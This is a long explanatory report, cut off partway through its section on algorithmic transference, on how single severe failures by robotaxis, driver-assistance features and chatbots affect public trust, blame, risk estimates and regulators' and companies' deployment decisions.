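# How single severe failures change trust in automated systems and their deployment

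## Trust, reliance and the people who react to a failure

Automated systems such as robotaxis, driver-assistance features and chatbots rarely kill or badly injure anyone. When one does, what happens to the system depends on much more than the amount of harm. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver three weeks after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Tesla kept selling Autopilot, which steers a car while the driver supervises, through years of investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role, according to its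 *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

The number of victims does not explain the difference. Some of it may come from how people form and lose trust in machines, and some from who can stop a service. The people with that power are often not the people who use the service.

Both cases involve a severe failure, meaning an event in which an automated system causes, or could easily have caused, death, serious injury or comparable harm. Near misses count because regulators act on those too. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, defines a related term, "imminent hazard", as an operating condition that carries a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue unrestricted until an investigation ends. Because an imminent hazard is a condition rather than an event, a regulator can find one before anyone has been harmed.

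### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definitions of trust come from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a much-cited review in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The agent can be a person or a machine. The review also quotes an older definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which emphasizes a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Combining the two gives a working definition of trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system because they expect it to perform well.

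*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) uses vulnerability to distinguish trust from confidence. Someone who loses little when a classifier mislabels a picture may be confident in it without trusting it with anything important. A passenger asleep in the back of a robotaxi is vulnerable to its mistakes, and so trusts it. Lee and See prefer to leave willingness out of the definition, because a heavy workload can also change what people are willing to do. The joint definition is slightly less precise, but this does little harm as long as trust is kept separate from behaviour.

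Reliance is what people do with a system, such as following its advice, using it or not checking it, as distinct from what they say about it. Lee and See connect the two through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system feed an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour so far as circumstances allow. An opinion poll measures something near the start of that chain and a count of rides measures the end, so the two may not always move together.

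Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads people to misuse it. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of the system's capabilities and leads people to reject automation that would have helped them, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused automated controllers. Whether a drop in trust after a severe failure is good or bad therefore depends on whether it brings trust closer to the system's actual reliability, as it may if people had overtrusted the system.

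How widely the drop in trust spreads also matters. Lee and See use "functional specificity" to mean how far a person's trust attaches to particular functions rather than the whole system. If a robotaxi drives into roadworks on a freeway, a passenger with highly specific trust will become warier of freeway trips but keep riding across town, while one with unspecific trust will trust the entire service less.

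The apparent cause of a failure also affects trust, because trust can rest on several kinds of information. Lee and See group them into performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers intended it for). A crash gives people reason to doubt the system's performance. They also have reason to doubt its process if the explanation is a flaw in the algorithm, and its purpose if the maker turns out to have had a motive to mislead. On Lee and See's reading of the literature, trust holds up fairly well when it rests on several of these kinds of information but is volatile when it rests on only one.

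### Why people keep using what they say they distrust

According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Other influences they name include people's confidence in their own skill, their workload, the time available and the effort of switching the automation on. A driver may tell a pollster that she does not trust lane-keeping software, then switch it on for the drive home after a night shift because she trusts her own driving at six in the morning even less. Conversely, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but be too busy to switch it on.

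Packaging can also lead people to subscribe to features they distrust. New Teslas in the United States no longer come with lane keeping, according to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*. Buyers who want it have to subscribe to Full Self-Driving, a more ambitious driver-assistance package, for $99 a month. Someone who wants lane keeping but distrusts the rest of the package will still count as a Full Self-Driving subscriber in Tesla's figures.

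People can keep using an automated system even after experiencing its failure directly. Freel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Parasuraman and others in which participants still relied on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. This was one laboratory task with no real engine at risk, but it shows that we can't assume people will stop using a system just because it failed badly.

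### Driver assistance, driverless operation and the operational design domain

Cruise and Autopilot differ in who is driving, which is a separate matter from trust. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself everywhere). The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart, defines Levels 0 to 2 as "You are driving", even if your feet are off the pedals and you aren't steering, and Levels 3 to 5 as "You are not driving" while the feature is on, even if you sit behind the wheel.

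Driver assistance systems steer the car and control its speed, but a human driver must supervise and remains responsible. Autopilot was one such system, at Level 2. At Level 3, the car drives itself but may ask the person to take over. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set limits and never needs a person to take over. The chart's example of Level 4 is a driverless taxi.

Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the levels of automation assign roles, and a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. After a crash with driver assistance, the maker can therefore always point to a person who should have been paying attention. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to share the blame. The distinction is less clear in practice. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep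 drivers attentive, and that a "critical safety gap" separated what drivers expected of the system from what it could do. The investigators traced this overtrust partly to the design.

The divide also determines which rules apply. California defines autonomous vehicles as Level 3 and above, and the driverless permits that the DMV took from Cruise exist only for such vehicles. Autopilot had no such permit for the state to suspend. A single company can have products on both sides of the divide, though. Tesla began commercial deployment of the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

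Every driving feature has an operational design domain, the roads, areas, hours and weather in which its maker intends it to operate. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, gives the examples of one feature that handles freeway traffic jams and another that drives in a single neighbourhood in good weather. The guide treats a stated automation level and domain as a promise to the public. California makes that promise binding for driverless cars. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to name the domain and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. Autopilot's limits were partly advisory, and NHTSA reviewed crashes in which drivers had used it on slippery roads against Tesla's recommendations. A firm boundary also allows a regulator or company to shrink the domain after a failure and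 leave the rest of the service running.

### Four parties who react

Users can stop riding, switch a feature off, cancel a subscription or watch the road more carefully. Most research on trust in automation measures this group's reaction. It often has the least effect on deployment, because each user decides only for themselves.

The wider public includes pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who share the road with a system they did not choose and cannot switch off. Most of them know the system only second-hand. Lee and See point out that reputation and gossip shape trust among people with no direct experience, so one widely reported crash can be nearly all a person knows about a service. The public acts mainly indirectly, by complaining to officials, voting and sitting on juries.

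Regulators can force companies to act, and courts can award damages. California's DMV can suspend or revoke a permit at once, and since April 2026 it can also impose milder restrictions on fleet size and on where, how fast and in what weather the cars operate, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). NHTSA investigates defects across the country, and its inquiry into Autopilot led to a recall that changed the warnings but left the feature in the cars. Regulators can also act against marketing. After an administrative judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading, Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its state licences by dropping the term from its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

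A company can do more than regulators require, or change course for its own reasons. In November 2026 the California DMV barred the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, from the state's freeways after several had entered active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every state but kept its city-street service running, Dnistran reported in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. In January 2026 Tesla removed Autopilot from new Model 3 and Model Y orders. Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026) attributed that decision to weak demand and profits. Investors can influence such choices by supplying or withholding money. CBT News reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said autonomous-vehicle technology will largely determine the company's long-term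 valuation, which gives Tesla a strong reason to keep pursuing it.

Deployment can therefore stop without any change in users' trust. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Regular passengers in Phoenix lost those rides after a ruling by another state's regulator, whatever they thought of the cars. Trust can also fall among users and the public while those who could stop the service let it continue.

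### What each kind of evidence can show

The statistics of rare events can show how far one failure should shift an estimate of risk, given the exposure (the number of miles, rides or conversations in which a failure could have occurred), but they cannot predict how people will react. The evidence that a bad event lowers trust more than a comparable good one raises it, a pattern called the trust asymmetry, comes mainly from questionnaire studies in which people say how much a piece of news would change their trust. Their answers do not show whether they would behave any differently.

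Laboratory experiments can establish cause, because the experimenter decides who sees a failure and when, but they cannot reproduce real danger. In an online experiment, Freel and colleagues had 364 people play the part of a military operator or a content moderator. Each person saw 14 images, on which the classifier made at most one error, and then gave a trust rating from 1 to 5.

Opinion surveys after real failures cover the wider public, including people who have never used the system, so they are a poor measure of reliance. Usage data measure reliance directly but do not show why people rely on the system or stop doing so, and they no longer indicate trust once a regulator has closed the service.

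Crash records show what went wrong only in reported crashes, and many Tesla crashes went unreported. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla largely received automatic data only from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Some of the worst crashes can also be missing because the crash destroyed the transmitter, as a 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office pointed out. Even a reported crash may tell outsiders little. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, had to work from redacted federal filings.

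Case histories of robotaxis, Autopilot and chatbots can show which party acted, in what order and on what stated grounds. But there are few of them, and they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. For example, Cruise had no driver in the car and held a permit that the state could suspend, while Tesla had a supervising driver and no such permit, so comparing these two cases alone cannot show which difference mattered most.

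## How far one failure should change an estimate of risk

Whether people overreact to a severe failure depends on how large a reaction the evidence warrants. A common starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that failures happen independently at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − exp(−rate × exposure).

A fleet that averages one severe failure per 100 million miles has about a 10% chance of having had at least one after 10 million miles, 63% after 100 million and 95% after 300 million. A company that keeps expanding will therefore almost certainly have a severe failure eventually, even if its cars never become less safe. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility that public backlash against one such crash could stop the whole industry.

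### How many miles it takes to show safety

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The chance that a fleet with that rate drives n miles without a death is (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's rate is below 1.09. This means that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, not that there is a 95% chance that this fleet is safer.

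The 275-million-mile figure is also a minimum. If one death occurs on the way, supporting the same claim requires about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data from about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure "silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already deployed them, so the public would bear the risk while the company gathered the evidence.

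Fleets have grown, and by the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. That does not mean it has passed their test, because people have died in crashes that involved its cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo as it pulled into a parking lot, and the impact threw the rider in front of another car. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after the mileage count ended, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

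The human figure of 1.09 covers all road deaths, whoever was at fault, so a fair comparison must include both deaths involving Waymo, even though few people would say Waymo caused either. Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Less severe crashes are common enough to give a clearer answer. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The second figure implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Chance could explain some of that gap but not most of it, because a count of 3 would be unlikely if the long-run average were above 9. One more crash would lower the reduction only from 95% to 93%. Fatal crashes are included in this category, so a single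 one would barely change the serious-injury estimate, even though it could greatly change an estimate based on deaths alone.

These are Waymo's own figures, and the method behind them comes from peer-reviewed work that includes Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a study of the company's first 56.7 million miles. An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a smaller but still large advantage of 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles. Results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

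Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also objects that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the technology on the road today may differ from what drove many of those miles (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a strict view under which test miles support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that drove them. Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, and even different manufacturers, to measure its overall effect. It evaluates each new release separately before deploying it. The pooled miles are good evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers so far, but weaker evidence about the current release.

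### A Bayesian estimate before and after a failure

Bayesian statistics gives a direct way to calculate how far one failure should move an estimate. It starts from a prior, which is what someone believes about the failure rate before seeing the new evidence. For Poisson events, a gamma distribution is a convenient prior because it works like an imaginary driving record. For example, a prior worth 1 failure in 100 million miles has a mean equal to that rate. The updated mean is the total number of failures, real and imaginary, divided by the total number of miles, real and imaginary.

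Suppose that a fleet about the size of Waymo's drives 270 million miles without a severe failure. Its estimated rate falls to 1 failure in 370 million miles, or 0.27 per 100 million. If it then has a failure, the estimate doubles to 2 in 370 million, or 0.54 per 100 million, which is where it stood after the first 85 million miles. The fleet would have to drive another 370 million miles without a failure to bring the estimate back to 0.27 (2 failures in 740 million miles).

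A correct estimator reacts more strongly to a failure than to a clean mile, so the trust asymmetry that questionnaire studies report is not enough to show that people are irrational. At an estimate of 0.27 failures per 100 million miles, the chance of a failure in the next million miles is about 0.27%. A failure would roughly double the estimate, while a clean million miles would lower it by about 0.27%. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out, so the estimator is not biased towards pessimism. A failure changes the estimate far more than a clean mile does because it is far less expected.

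Doubling the estimate need not change the decision. If the failures in this example are deaths, the probability that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers rises from about 2% to 9%. This increase is a good reason to investigate, but the fleet is still probably safer than the drivers it replaces.

All of these numbers depend on the prior. The table repeats the calculation for four priors, with rates per 100 million miles.

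| Prior | Estimate after 270 million clean miles | Estimate after one failure | Clean miles needed to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 failures in 50 million miles | 0.16 | 0.47 | 640 million |
| 1 failure in 100 million miles | 0.27 | 0.54 | 370 million |
| 5 failures in 500 million miles | 0.65 | 0.78 | 154 million |
| 1 failure in 1 billion miles | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.27 billion |

The first three priors have the same mean but differ in how firmly someone holds them. The failure triples the estimate under the loosest prior and raises it by only a fifth under the firmest. The last prior is more optimistic. Under it, the failure doubles a very low estimate, which then takes more than a billion clean miles to return to its earlier level. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about how much a failure matters even if they agree about everything that happened on the road. But under every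 prior in the table, it takes more than 100 million clean miles to offset one failure.

A company could choose a prior that suits it. Even an honest assessor can go wrong, because a mathematically convenient prior, such as the gamma, may bring in unjustified assumptions. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose a cautious alternative, called conservative Bayesian inference, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

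In one example, an assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that a fleet is 100 times safer than human drivers. The fleet then needs to drive 69 million miles without a death to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the fleet needs to drive 476 million miles without a death.

A death lowers confidence far more under this method than under the gamma prior. If one occurs just after the 69 million miles, Zhao and colleagues' formula requires about 1.5 billion further miles without a death to restore the lost confidence. The requirement is so large because, under the least favourable prior, the assessor's 90% belief becomes a belief that the cars are almost perfect, and such cars would hardly ever have had that death. The result is a worst case rather than a best estimate. It is most useful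 as a check on a company that attributes a death to bad luck and asks to carry on.

The same method can be used to quantify Reimer's objection. Suppose the company updates its software after the old version has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is only 99% certain, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own to support the same claim, and at 80% certainty it needs about 170 million. Even modest doubt about an update can therefore make a long record much less valuable as evidence.

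### When one failure reveals more than a count

The calculations so far count every failure equally, whatever its cause. A diagnostic failure, which reveals something lasting about a system or its maker, warrants a larger change in the estimate of risk.

A defect that every car shares is the clearest case. A human driver's mistake at a junction reveals little about the driver in the next car. Robotaxis in a fleet run largely the same software, so a defect in one is probably in all of them. Suppose investigators trace the failure in the earlier gamma example to an update the fleet received 20 million miles before. The 250 million miles before the update provide no evidence about the new defect. If only the last 20 million miles count, the estimate is 2 failures in 120 million miles, or 1.67 per 100 million. That is worse than the human death rate of 1.09, whereas the pooled estimate of 0.54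 was better. Discarding all the older miles goes too far if the update changed only a small part of the software, but the decision to keep the cars running may depend on what the investigators find.

Shared defects can also cause many failures at once, which would be extremely unlikely under the Poisson model. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxi service in Wuhan, China, appeared to shut down suddenly. Cars stopped across the city, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI.

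Automated cars may reveal a shared fault without crashing. According to Sataua, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, on November 5, 2026. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. It said the latest incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they do not add to a count of crashes. But when three cars make the same mistake after an attempted fix, the most likely explanation is a fault they share.

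Shared software also allows one successful fix to remove the defect from every car. The estimated risk should then fall much faster than it would through miles without a failure alone. But the company has to show that the fix works, and ordinary driving will take a long time to show this if the situation that caused the failure is rare.

A failure can also be of a type engineers had thought impossible. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) used conservative Bayesian inference to study software that monitors a self-driving car and decides whether to intervene. The software can err by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. In their scenario, an assessor has just reached 95% confidence in the software when it makes its first mistake.

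If a monitor makes a type of mistake that the assessor had believed might be impossible, worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no amount of error-free operation can restore it. This is because, under the least favourable prior, a monitor that meets the target could never make that mistake, so this monitor must fall short of the target. Confidence can recover if earlier evidence shows that each type of mistake has at least a tiny chance of happening, but this can take about ten trillion error-free decisions. An assessor who knew that a failure had occurred, but not its type, would require only about a thousandth as many. Companies that record failures without their type can therefore regain confidence much too easily.

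Dishonesty about one failure can justify a larger change in the estimate than the failure itself, because it reduces the value of the whole record. If the company whose fleet has 270 million clean miles is found to report only half of its failures, those miles count as only 135 million, and the estimate rises from 0.27 to 0.43 per 100 million without any new crash. If nobody can trust the reports at all, the estimate returns to the prior's 1 per 100 million.

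### What the model leaves out

Simple mileage counts ignore differences in driving conditions. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets in cities without appreciable snowfall, so it provides little evidence of how the cars handle freeways or blizzards. Failures may also cluster in conditions that a fleet has not yet encountered. Salako and Muhammad allowed for this possibility in a second calculation. As error-free operation accumulated, worst-case confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero, because a long stretch of easy conditions could also explain a very long run without errors.

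A crash count also doesn't show who was at fault. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Those crashes belong in a comparison with human drivers, whose crash rates also include crashes caused by others. But most of them are much weaker evidence about Waymo's software than a crash in which a Waymo drove into someone.

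The estimate of risk also leaves open how safe a fleet has to be. Reimer told Sataua that robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers if they are to expand. Kalra and Paddock's method requires a fleet to drive about 2.75 billion miles without a death to show a death rate one-tenth of the human rate. Waymo averaged about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026 and would need more than 13 years to drive that far at the same pace. In the exchange that Jones quotes, Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, said that how confident anyone can be after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how confident they could be before it. Most of the evidence that a fleet meets Reimer's standard would have to come from the system's design and from testing before release.

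## Questionnaire studies of bad news and machine error

Someone who estimates risk correctly will change their estimate more after a failure than after a mile without one, so some asymmetry in trust is reasonable. Researchers have mostly measured this asymmetry by asking people how a piece of news would change their trust. In the best-known survey, from April 1992, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked respondents how much each of 45 events would raise or lower their trust in the managers of a fictitious nuclear power plant. Respondents rated each event as though it were the only one, according to the survey's archive record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998).

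Slovic's 1993 paper reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, re-analysed all the answers, on a scale from −7 to +7. On average, the bad events lowered trust by 4.73 points and the good events raised it by 3.07, so the effect of the bad events was about one and a half times as large.

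That ratio depends on which events Slovic chose. Some came in matching pairs, such as good and poor record keeping, but others had no counterpart. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job lowered trust the most, and it is hard to think of equally extreme good news. Physical danger does not explain the ranking. A serious accident that staff brought under control was among the least damaging of the bad events, far below a cover-up. Among the good events, giving a local board the authority to close the plant raised trust the most, while five years without problems raised it less than encouraging the public to tour the plant.

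Slovic explained the asymmetry partly by visibility. Bad news usually concerns a specific incident, such as an accident or a lie, whereas good performance often means that nothing happens, and it is unclear how many good events to count in a day of safe operation. Slovic also argued that people give bad events more weight when they notice them, and that they find sources of bad news more credible. Siegrist and Cvetkovich later found some support for the last point. On average, people were more willing to trust a message that a food colouring was harmful than one that it was safe.

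Slovic's remaining reason is that distrust sustains itself. People who distrust an organization avoid it and interpret later news about it in light of that distrust. Someone who gives up robotaxis after a crash, for example, will not experience any improvement in the cars.

### Prior attitudes

Slovic wrote that trust can be "destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". Eiser and White pointed out that trust would soon disappear if people always reacted that way. They suspected the survey had exaggerated the asymmetry because many people already disliked nuclear power, so the bad news confirmed what they believed.

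To test this, they wrote six good and six bad events and told participants that these had happened in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. The bad events had the larger effect on trust in the nuclear industry, while the good events had the larger effect in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. They found a similar difference between food colourings and vitamins, with good news having the larger effect for vitamins.

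*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad events had more effect than good ones overall, largely because most respondents opposed the technology. Those with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. People with intermediate views still reacted more strongly to bad news, which suggests that prior attitudes do not explain the whole asymmetry. Bad news may have an especially strong effect on opinions of a new kind of automated system, because many people will not yet have a firm view of it.

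Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that existing trust tends to persist through both good and bad news. In two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, people who already distrusted the industry reported less trust than others after either kind of news. In the nuclear survey, they also judged bad news to be more informative than good news. A crash could therefore widen the gap between a robotaxi company's supporters and its critics. But researchers cannot randomly assign people's prior attitudes, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these results.

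### Events, policies and false alarms

Eiser and White also sorted Slovic's 45 items into single events, such as an accident, and policies, such as careful training of employees. They expected policies to matter more because a policy affects many events. They then tested the same idea in a smaller experiment. The table gives the average change in trust, ignoring its direction.

| | Good event | Good policy | Bad event | Bad policy |
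|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's survey (maximum 7) | 2.50 | 3.64 | 5.10 | 4.35 |
| Later experiment (maximum 3) | 0.83 | 1.69 | 1.55 | 1.68 |

Good policies affected trust more than good events did. A single bad event affected trust more than a bad policy in Slovic's survey, and almost as much in the later experiment. In both studies a bad event changed trust about twice as much as a good one, while good and bad policies had much more similar effects, so most of the trust asymmetry comes from events. A company that has had a crash may regain more trust by announcing a binding new safety rule than by publicizing an instance of excellent driving.

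The kind of error matters too. Eiser and White used a classification from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. Someone watching for danger can make a miss (treating a dangerous situation as safe) or a false alarm (treating a safe one as dangerous). Participants rated both kinds of error, as well as correct decisions, by the managers of a nuclear plant. The managers were open about what had happened in only half of the cases.

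Trust rose after an open false alarm, in which managers shut down the plant and warned residents because of a faulty sensor. It rose even more than after an open and correct warning. Only a concealed miss lowered trust severely. An open miss did much less damage, even though managers in the example had ignored signs of corrosion before a toxic release. Eiser and White report the same basic pattern for vaccines, computer viruses and new drugs, but they tested only one event at a time and expect people to lose patience with repeated false alarms.

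### Accidents as signals

These comparisons do not explain why some accidents cause trouble for a whole industry while others with more victims do not. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic argued that people treat some accidents as signals of what else could go wrong. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths, but it led to stricter regulation, stronger public opposition and heavy costs for the nuclear industry. A train crash that kills many people may have much smaller consequences, because people think they understand trains and do not expect worse to follow.

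An accident's value as a signal depends on what people think it reveals, but it is diagnostic only if it does reveal something lasting. The construction-zone errors that led California to ban Waymo from driving on freeways were probably both a signal and diagnostic.

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others developed the idea into a framework called the social amplification of risk. News media, scientists, campaigners and public agencies all pass on information about an accident, and each can make the risk seem larger or smaller. People then act on the version that reaches them, for example by avoiding a product or demanding new rules. The effects can spread from the company responsible to its competitors and to other technologies.

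The framework also covers attenuation, in which a serious risk attracts little concern. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018. According to *How safe is safe enough* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), none of those deaths drew nearly as much attention as the one caused by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona. The framework describes this contrast well but does little to predict which accident will be amplified next.

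### Who gets the blame

Whether people blame a company for a crash may depend on whether a human was supposed to be driving. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested this with short fictional stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Some cars had a main driver and a second driver that monitored the first and could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and responsibility for the death from 0 to 100.

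When only one driver made a mistake, people put most of the blame on that driver, human or machine. They divided blame differently when both drivers were at fault, because the main driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the second failed to step in. In one experiment, participants gave the machine or its maker an average blame rating of 75.6 when the car was fully automated, like a robotaxi, but only 59.5 when a human was supervising, as with Tesla's Autopilot. This difference may help explain why the public tolerates failures of driver assistance that it would not tolerate from a robotaxi.

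In the first two experiments, people also blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine when both had erred. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards the makers of such cars. But the gap shrank to about 11 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles, and to 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. This last gap was statistically significant but too small to support much of a prediction about juries.

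Other experiments have found that people blame automated cars more than human drivers. In one by Hong, described in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 248 people read about crashes caused by either a self-driving car or a human. They blamed the self-driving car more, and assigned more blame when someone died. This does not really contradict Awad and colleagues' main result, since Hong compared separate crashes rather than two drivers who shared one car.

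*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reports that Li and others found people held both manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash caused by an automated car than for one caused by a human driver. Regulators who expect such blame have a reason to act quickly after a robotaxi crash, whatever passengers think.

Some people blame chatbots and other generative AI systems themselves for harm. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in fictional cases such as a faked kidnapping and a harmful weight-loss plan. The participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system, and 36% assigned some to the system.

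The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user instead of to the company in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. An AI company may therefore avoid part of the blame for a failure even when people are angry about what its product did. However, the participants decided alone, without hearing lawyers' arguments or talking with other jurors.

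### How safe people say a car must be

In required-safety studies, researchers ask people what safety record an automated car would need before they accepted it. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018) reports a survey-based estimate that the public would accept such cars only if they cut road deaths by that much. Shariff and colleagues asked about individual choice in three studies with 4,566 participants in total. In the first, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

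Part of the reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median participant in the first study thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated themselves more highly also demanded more from the car. But in the third study, people wanted an automated car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average, compared with 68% for a human taxi driver. Some of this gap may reflect algorithm aversion.

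Shariff and colleagues then told half the participants in the third study that most people overestimate their own abilities. These participants rated their own driving about 12 percentile points lower and demanded less of human taxi drivers, but their demands on automated cars did not fall significantly. Overrating one's own driving is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of those demands.

The exact thresholds deserve little weight. Being safer than 79% of drivers is different from having 79% fewer crashes, and Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in the first study confused the two. The second study may have added to the confusion by giving examples of reductions in the risk of death but having people answer with a ranking among drivers. Participants also had not seen a record like Waymo's, so their answers do not show how they would respond to one.

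A safety threshold also does not predict how people will react when a car that meets it kills someone. Shariff and colleagues suggest that promises of safety could make the reaction worse. They cite experiments by Koehler and Gershoff on betrayal aversion, the tendency to react especially badly when a protective product causes harm. Participants awarded higher damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. They also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to protect them over one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If robotaxis provoke the same feeling, a company that mainly advertises safety may lose more trust after a crash than one that advertises convenience.

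### From one algorithm to another

A failure may also reduce trust in systems that were not involved. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments that tested this with 3,724 participants. In a typical experiment, participants read that either one state's algorithm or one state's employee had miscalculated welfare benefits. They then estimated how likely another state's algorithm or employee was to make mistakes in the same job.

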